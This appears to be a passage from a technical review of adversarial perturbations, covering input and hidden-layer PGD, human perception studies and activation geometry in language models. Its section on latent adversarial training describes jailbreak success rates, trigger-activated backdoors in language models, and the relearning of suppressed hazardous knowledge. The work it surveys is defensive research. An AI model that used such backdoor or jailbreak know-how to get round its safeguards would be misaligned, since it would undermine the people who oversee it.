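$$\Sigma_r = \tfrac12\Sigma + \tfrac1\lambda I + \sqrt{\tfrac1\lambda\Sigma + \tfrac14\Sigma^2},$$

where $\lambda$ falls as the budget grows. (They prove this for small budgets and a slightly simplified attack.) Suppose $\mu = (1, 0.2)$ and the variances are 1 and 0.01. The standard gradient is then $(1, 20)$, which is 76 degrees from $\mu$. With $\lambda = 10$ the angle falls to 49 degrees, and with $\lambda = 1$ to 14 degrees. The robust classifier has mostly stopped using the second input, although that input is informative.

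Another explanation starts from Nakkiran's description of the gradient as having a component along the surface that contains natural images, which changes their content, and a component off it, which looks random. Adversarial training penalises sensitivity to both. A network can lose its sensitivity to off-surface changes without losing accuracy, since natural images never vary in those directions, but it needs some sensitivity along the surface to tell the classes apart. Adversarial training should therefore shrink the off-surface component more. In the tilted example, reducing the weight on $x_2$ from 10 to 0.1 reduces the angle between the gradient and the data from 84 degrees to 6, and every natural point keeps its label.

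The robust network loses useful information in the Gaussian model but not in the off-surface explanation. Ilyas and colleagues' robust CIFAR-10 network had 90.8% accuracy on unperturbed images, compared with 95.3% for the standard one. This suggests that some of the information it lost was useful, though adversarial training could lower accuracy for other reasons.

### One perturbation for many images

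Akhtar, Jalwana and colleagues (2021), in *Attack to Fool and Explain Deep Networks*, doubt that standard networks are as poorly aligned with human vision as ordinary attacks suggest. A perturbation computed for one image depends heavily on that image, they argue, so it is a poor guide to how the classifier treats a class in general. They instead look for a single perturbation $p$ that makes the network assign as many different images as possible to a target class:

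$$\max_p \; P\big(K(I + p) = t\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert p \rVert \le \eta,$$

where $K$ is the classifier and $I$ is an image drawn from a large collection. Each step follows the average gradient over a sample of images.

Averaging gradients over many images can reveal a shared pattern that is barely detectable in any single gradient. Suppose each image's gradient is the sum of a shared part of length 1 and a part of length 10 that is unrelated from image to image. In the average of 400 gradients, the shared part still has length 1, but the unrelated parts mostly cancel, leaving a length of about 0.5.

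Akhtar and colleagues use the method to fool a network by computing the perturbation over images of one source class, such as ostriches, with a constraint that stops it from affecting other classes. To explain a network, they use images of any class, start from a seed image, and repeatedly concentrate the perturbation on the regions that most strongly activate the deeper layers. On standard ImageNet classifiers such as VGG-16, this version produced patterns that people can recognise as parts of the target object.

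This is good evidence that standard networks respond to some recognisable patterns. It is weaker evidence about ordinary PGD, because concentrating on strongly activating regions helps select patterns that look like objects. The perturbation for a single image could still be mostly the unrelated part.

### Whether the perturbations affect people

Researchers judging their own pictures may see what they expect, so experiments on people who don't know the target are more convincing. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, recruited 119 participants online and showed them images perturbed by $\ell_2$ PGD on a standard ResNet-50 or on robust versions of it. Participants saw each image for 200 milliseconds, then chose one of nine animal categories.

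When untargeted attacks with a budget of 30 were computed on a robust network trained at a budget of 3, participants named something other than the original animal in about 90% of responses. For targeted attacks, they chose the target category about 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Attacks with the same budget computed on the standard network had almost no effect on participants.

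A budget of 30 is small compared with the typical distance of 130 between two ImageNet photographs, but it is visible. Spread evenly, it changes each pixel value by about 20 out of 255. Two comparisons show that size alone doesn't explain the effect. According to the supplement to *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*, random perturbations in this range raised people's error rate only from 11.6% to 13.4%. Blending in a photograph of the target category, within the same budget, didn't make people choose that category more often.

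The effect didn't depend on the choice of starting image. Participants chose the target 55% of the time when the attack started from arbitrary photographs, and 70% when it started from random noise. Disruption was about the same when the images stayed on the screen for 800 milliseconds, so the brief display didn't cause the effect. People needed a perturbation about twice as large as a separately trained robust network did to make errors at the same rate.

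Gaziv and colleagues describe the perturbations as "wormholes" between categories, which suggests a weakness in human vision. A simpler reading is that PGD added parts of the target animal to the images and participants correctly reported what they saw. Either way, the perturbations contained something that people associate with the target, even though people share neither the network's weights nor its training data. The result applies to large perturbations computed on robust networks and doesn't show that the much smaller perturbations that fool standard networks have recognisable content.

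The evidence for subtler effects is more mixed. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports that people can be influenced by perturbations they might dismiss as harmless image artefacts. *Fooling the primate brain with minimal, targeted image manipulation* (2020) describes altered faces and noise patterns to which face-selective neurons in macaques responded as if the images belonged to the target category. The images also misled human observers.

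Researchers have also tested whether people can guess the label a network gives to an adversarial image. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports reliable agreement between people and networks on several kinds of image, including patterns that resemble television static. But *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that agreement was almost at chance after controlling for the choice of images and answer options. Participants seemed to make educated guesses from superficial properties such as colour.

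Gaziv and colleagues avoided part of this problem by using randomly chosen images and the same nine answers throughout. But participants had to pick one of those answers, so a patch of green might have been enough for "frog" if nothing else on the list fit. Asking people to describe the images in their own words would be a harder test.

### When a changed image explains a decision

A counterfactual explanation describes what would have to change for the network to make a different decision. For an image classifier, it is usually a slightly altered image that receives another label. By this definition, every successful attack produces a counterfactual explanation, but if the change looks like noise, people cannot use the explanation even though it is accurate.

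Ilyas and colleagues argue that a better explanation method alone can't fix this. If a network relies on non-robust features, an explanation that includes them will be unintelligible, and one that omits them will misrepresent the network. Akhtar and colleagues have a related concern about methods that use a separate image generator to make the altered image look realistic. It is unclear how much of the result then comes from the classifier rather than the generator.

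Attacks on a robust network partly avoid this conflict, because the altered image depends only on the network and is often intelligible. But the image explains only that network's decision. If a hospital uses a standard classifier, a clear counterfactual from a robust version could show a property that the standard classifier ignores.

The budget also matters, because PGD's final image usually lies well beyond the boundary and so exaggerates the change needed to alter the decision. A better choice is the first image on the path with the new label, or an image found by an attack that minimises distance. Even then, many different perturbations may each be enough to change the decision. Paiton and colleagues, for example, found 50 perpendicular ones for each image.

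PGD also alters many properties at once, and some of them may have no effect on the label. Suppose an attack turns "cat" into "dog" by lengthening the snout and darkening the fur. To find out which change mattered, one can make each separately in the original photograph with ordinary image editing. If a longer snout changes the label on its own, for this cat and for others, snout length is a reasonable explanation of the network's decision. If neither edit changes the label, the network was probably responding to something in the perturbation that people can't see.

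## Perturbing hidden activations directly

PGD can also change a hidden layer's activations while the input stays fixed. Its path then depends only on the layers after that one, not on how the earlier layers respond to the input.

### The update

A network can be written as $g(h(x))$, where $a = h(x)$ is a hidden layer's activation vector for an input $x$, and $g$ is all the later layers. The attack adds a perturbation $\delta$ to $a$. The $\ell_2$ update is the same as for an input, except that each step follows the gradient $\nabla_\delta L(g(a+\delta^t), y)$. The projection keeps $a + \delta$ inside a ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around $a$.

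In the last feature layer, this gradient is the mixture of boundary normals derived earlier, without the Jacobian. The weights already give those boundaries exactly, so the method is more useful in earlier layers, where later layers bend the boundary.

### Why the budget needs a scale

A ReLU network illustrates why a hidden-layer budget has no fixed meaning. Multiplying one layer's weights and biases by 10 and dividing the next layer's weights by 10 leaves the network's output unchanged for every input, but makes the activations between those layers ten times as long. A perturbation of length 1 that was 10% of the length of a typical activation is now 1% of it.

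Published budgets often lack this information. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) uses a radius of 2.0 at four depths in each of three language models. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) uses 6.0 at the embedding layer and at layers 8, 16 and 24. Activation norms in language models generally grow with depth, so a fixed radius is a smaller relative change in later layers. The two papers also perturb different models, so a radius of 6.0 in one isn't necessarily a larger relative change than 2.0 in the other.

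The attack may also never reach its budget. The second recipe takes 16 steps with a learning rate of 0.001. If each step changes every entry by about 0.001, as happens with some common optimisers, the perturbation of one 4,096-entry vector grows to a length of about 1, well short of the budget of 6.

Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) point out in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* that individual neurons also differ in how much their activations vary. They tried a distance measure that adjusts for this, but it made no clear difference to their results. They still describe the perturbation size as hard to interpret or to choose in a principled way.

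### Hidden layers of image classifiers

One solution is to measure how far an ordinary attack on the input moves each layer. Kumari, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models*, set the budget for layer $i$ in proportion to

$$\text{mean}_x\,\lVert h_i(x) - h_i(x_{\text{adv}})\rVert_\infty,$$

the average, over test images, of the largest change in any single activation. They then ran $\ell_\infty$ PGD on the hidden layers of robust image classifiers. The later layers alone were less robust than the whole network, and robustness mostly fell with depth before rising again near the output.

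Part of this result follows from the design. If the box of allowed activations contains the ones an input attack produces, a perfect search of the box must do at least as much damage as the input attack. The search can also combine changes to different neurons that no small input change could produce together.

Kumari and colleagues got their more practical result by fine-tuning each robust network for one to five epochs on a mixture of perturbed inputs and perturbed activations, a method they called latent adversarial training. The table compares it with the same amount of ordinary adversarial training. SVHN is a dataset of house number photographs.

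| Dataset | Ordinary: under PGD | Latent: under PGD | Ordinary: unperturbed | Latent: unperturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 47.12% | 53.84% | 87.27% | 87.80% |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.72% | 27.03% | 60.38% | 60.94% |
| SVHN | 54.58% | 60.23% | 91.88% | 91.65% |
| Restricted ImageNet | 17.52% | 22.00% | 91.83% | 89.86% |
| MNIST | 93.75% | 94.21% | 98.40% | 98.38% |

Training on perturbed activations made the networks more robust to PGD attacks on the input images. Adding Gaussian noise to the same layers had almost no effect. The CIFAR-10 network also did better against SPSA and against attacks transferred from another network, which makes it less likely that the gain came from gradient masking. But the figures are for the best layer in each network, so they probably overstate the method's benefit slightly.

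More recent work uses hidden perturbations to improve accuracy on ordinary images. *Learning to Perturb Hidden Representations for Generalizable Deep Learning* (Li, 2026) learns one perturbation per class instead of one per image. It computes each perturbation with three PGD steps, using the gradient averaged over the class's images. For classes with below-average accuracy, the perturbation raises the loss, so the network must learn to classify a wider range of activations correctly. For the other classes, it lowers the loss.

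On CIFAR-100, this reduced a ResNet-110's error rate from 24.56% to 21.92%. A similar method that perturbs only the logits reached 22.65%, and dropout reached 23.85%. Perturbing the output of the network's third stage worked best and added about 18% to training time.

Li allows smaller perturbations in earlier layers because the layers that follow can amplify them. Li multiplies the bound by a constant, such as 0.7, for each layer further from the output. This rule accounts for the number of remaining layers but not for the scale of the activations, so the rescaled ReLU network above would still need a different bound.

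A class-level perturbation could also be a useful probe. In the last feature layer, the averaged gradient points towards the classes that the network most often confuses with the chosen one. Li analyses only how training with these perturbations affects accuracy, not their directions.

### Latent adversarial training of language models

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and predicts a probability for each possible next token. Every token has an activation vector, and each layer adds its output to that vector. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. PGD can make small changes to activations but not to tokens, because tokens are discrete. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) gives the ability to change activations as the reason PGD suits the inner search.

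Casper and colleagues trained models while perturbing their hidden activations to raise the loss on desirable outputs. They hoped this would trigger failures for which nobody had yet found an input, and weren't trying to defend against someone who can edit activations. In most of their experiments, perturbing hidden activations gave a better balance of ordinary performance and robustness than perturbing the input (or, for text, the token embeddings). However, it was worse at removing planted "trojan" responses in one of two experiments on Llama-2-7B-chat, and some settings made those responses more entrenched.

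Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) used a targeted version in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*. Each training example has a prompt, a desirable response $y$ and an undesirable one $\tilde y$.

1. Run PGD on the residual stream to make $\tilde y$ more likely. Perturb only the prompt's tokens, usually at four evenly spaced layers, each with its own $\ell_2$ budget.
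2. Hold the perturbations fixed and train the weights to make $y$ likely and $\tilde y$ unlikely.
3. Also train on ordinary text, or penalise changes in the model's predictions on it, to preserve its general abilities.

They chose the budgets by trying several. On Llama-3-8B, they tested six ways of eliciting harmful responses. The most effective one succeeded 48.8% of the time against the original model, 13.5% after ordinary refusal training and 6.8% after latent adversarial training. The score on a general knowledge test fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. The latent version also perturbed the token embeddings, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of perturbing the deeper layers.

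The method also worked on backdoors, which are harmful behaviours that a secret trigger phrase activates. Sheshadri and colleagues trained against them without using the phrase. They then had a separate reward model score responses given after the trigger. For one model, ordinary preference training raised the average score from −12.9 to −8.7, and latent adversarial training raised it to 2.7. The perturbations apparently activated enough of the backdoor behaviour for training to suppress it.

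Suppressing a behaviour may not remove the underlying knowledge. After the researchers trained models to forget hazardous knowledge, they retrained them repeatedly on two examples of the forgotten text. This restored an average of 74.7% of the lost performance in models trained to forget without latent adversarial training, and 59.9% in those trained with it. *Same Question, Different Words* (2025) also uses latent adversarial training to make models less sensitive to how a prompt is worded.

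### What counts as a boundary in a language model

A language model computes a logit for each token from its final activations, so there is a boundary where two tokens have equal logits, just as there is between two classes. If the model always outputs the most probable token, crossing that boundary changes the output. But models often sample from the distribution, and then changing a token's probability from 49% to 51% makes almost no difference. Many boundaries also separate tokens with nearly the same meaning, such as "big" and "large".

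A second option is to choose a measure of change in the output and a threshold for it. The boundary is then the set of activations at which the change reaches the threshold, so it depends on the original activation and the threshold as well as on the model.

For whole responses, researchers often use a classifier that judges whether the text shows a behaviour, such as refusing a request. They can then place the boundary where the behaviour has a probability of one half. This boundary depends on both the model and the judge, so the judge's errors shift it. Sheshadri and colleagues estimate that, in some cases, most of the responses their automatic judge counted as successful attacks were false positives. PGD also can't follow a gradient through sampled text, so latent adversarial training raises the probability of one particular response instead. The model may cross the behavioural boundary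 with quite different words, or assign that response a higher probability without crossing the boundary.

### How far activations can move

In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) measured how a model's output changes as its activations move from those of one prompt to those of another. They took the last token's activations after the first layer, $A$ for the first prompt and $B$ for the second, replaced $A$ with $A + \alpha(B - A)$ for 50 values of $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, and recorded how far the final activations moved.

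For dissimilar prompts, the output hardly changed at first, then jumped, then levelled off near the output for $B$. The paper calls the flat parts stable regions. The jump was sharper in larger models and after more training, and models with random weights showed almost no jump. Hundreds or thousands of internal units switched sign between two prompts that seemed to be separated by only one jump, so stable regions must be far larger than the regions in which a piecewise linear network is exactly linear. Several model families showed the pattern, but Gemma didn't.

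For similar prompts, the output changed almost linearly, which Janiak and colleagues interpret as a sign that both prompts lie in one region. But each curve plots the change in output relative to the total change between its two prompts, so its shape doesn't show how large that total change was.

In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) rotated activations towards a chosen direction without changing their length. They recorded the smallest angle $\alpha$ at which activations near the output moved by more than a threshold. Some directions were random, and others came from pairs of prompts that differ in one concept, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home".

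They then mixed two directions in proportions set by an angle $\varphi$ and fitted the exponent $p$ in

$$\Big(\frac{\sin\alpha\cos\varphi}{\sin\alpha_1}\Big)^p + \Big(\frac{\sin\alpha\sin\varphi}{\sin\alpha_2}\Big)^p = 1,$$

where $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ are the threshold angles for the two directions alone. If $p = 2$, the model is no more sensitive to the pure directions than to their mixtures. If $p$ is larger, mixtures have to go further. The median was 2.30 for concept directions in Gemma-2-9B and 2.02 for random ones, and the exponent for concept directions stayed above 2 in five other models.

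The difference is consistent but small. For two equally sensitive directions, $p = 2.3$ means an even mixture has to go only about 5% further than either one alone. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim connect this to superposition, because a network whose features overlap needs to ignore small interference while still responding to real features. They also suggest that later layers may instead push unusual activations back towards the ones that text normally produces.

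Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) found signs of such a return in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*. They sent circles of activations through several layers and measured where neighbouring points moved apart. Natural activations lay in basins, where points spread out relatively little, separated by ridges where they spread out more. In Llama 3.1 8B, the most probable next token was in English script in one basin and Chinese in the next, so at least some of these ridges coincide with an observable change in output.

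They also used the basins to choose how far to push English activations towards Chinese. On 10,000 tokens of web text, 6.6% of the resulting tokens were clearly not Chinese, compared with 8.2% when they used the best fixed distance. This is modest evidence that the basins matter for the output as well as the geometry.

These three studies followed lines or circles chosen in advance rather than using PGD, so the distance to a jump is only an upper bound on the distance to the nearest one. Casper and colleagues cite Fort's 2023 finding that language models can be very sensitive to small optimised perturbations. Both results can be true, just as an image classifier can tolerate random noise and still fail under PGD.

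### Whether any input produces the activation

The main objection to direct perturbation is that there may be no input that produces the activations it finds. This matters much less for training than for measurement, because one can test the trained model on real inputs, as Kumari and colleagues and Sheshadri and colleagues did. In measurement, finding a boundary close to an activation reveals little about the model's behaviour if the activations of every input fall on the same side of it.

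*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves a strict version of the objection for steering, which adds a fixed vector to the activations. A model with a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length has finitely many prompts, so its natural activations are isolated points in a continuous space. Under mild assumptions about the network and its initial weights, a steered activation has zero probability of exactly matching one of these points. The same is presumably true of the end points of PGD.

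But the proof concerns exact matches. Moving an activation by a billionth of its length also stops it from exactly matching any activation that a prompt produces, without noticeably changing the output. Mishra and colleagues leave open the question that matters in practice, which is whether some prompt produces a nearby activation with the same effect.

Which vectors a network can produce also depends on which inputs are allowed. *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (Jiang and Haghtalab, 2025) proves that common transformers can produce any output vectors if the input vectors can take any values. Each block computes $x + f(\mathrm{LN}(x))$, where LN rescales its input to a standard size. The second term is therefore bounded, so $x$ can make up the difference between it and any target output. The result doesn't carry over to real prompts, which supply only the vectors that belong to tokens.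 It also gives no efficient way to find the input that produces a given output.

One test is to search for an input that produces the activation. Mishra and colleagues used an algorithm that tries every token in the vocabulary at each position until the activations match. It recovered the prompts from natural activations, but with steered activations it failed at the first token for every prompt in all three small models they tested. The token that produced the closest activation was usually the one in the original prompt, even with strong steering. This would be expected if the steering vector is roughly orthogonal to the differences between natural activations, because steering then moves the activation away from every prompt's natural activation.

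In image classifiers, gradients can guide the search for an input that produces the perturbed activations. Kumari and colleagues perturbed a hidden layer, then changed the image within the usual perturbation limit to bring its activations as close as possible to the perturbed ones. They alternated between these two steps. On CIFAR-10, this reduced accuracy to 47.46%, almost the same as the 47.41% under ordinary PGD. Accuracy doesn't measure how closely the activations matched, so a study of boundaries should also report the remaining distance between the image's activations and the perturbed ones.

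A quicker test compares the perturbed activation with natural ones, for example by checking whether it is further from its nearest natural neighbour than natural activations usually are from theirs. Casper and colleagues build a looser check into the attack by clipping activations to the range seen in the current batch. The resulting box still contains large regions without natural activations. For example, if an activation vector has 4,096 independent components, each with a standard deviation of 1 and a range of −3 to 3, a corner of the box is three times as far from the centre as a typical vector.

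Synthetic activations can behave differently from natural ones even when their mean and covariance match. Finlayson and colleagues drew such synthetic activations, then measured how much a few layers changed the length of both kinds. Natural activations usually grew, while synthetic ones often shrank. At the best layer of each model, a random natural activation scored higher on this measure than a random synthetic one 96.5% to 99.7% of the time. As the synthetic activations passed through more layers, their growth approached the natural rate.

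The same measurement would work on PGD perturbations. If a perturbation grows at the natural rate from the start, it passes a test that the synthetic ones failed, although this wouldn't prove that a prompt can produce the perturbed activation. If it shrinks first, the later layers are probably correcting part of it, so its length overstates how far the activation had to move to change the output.
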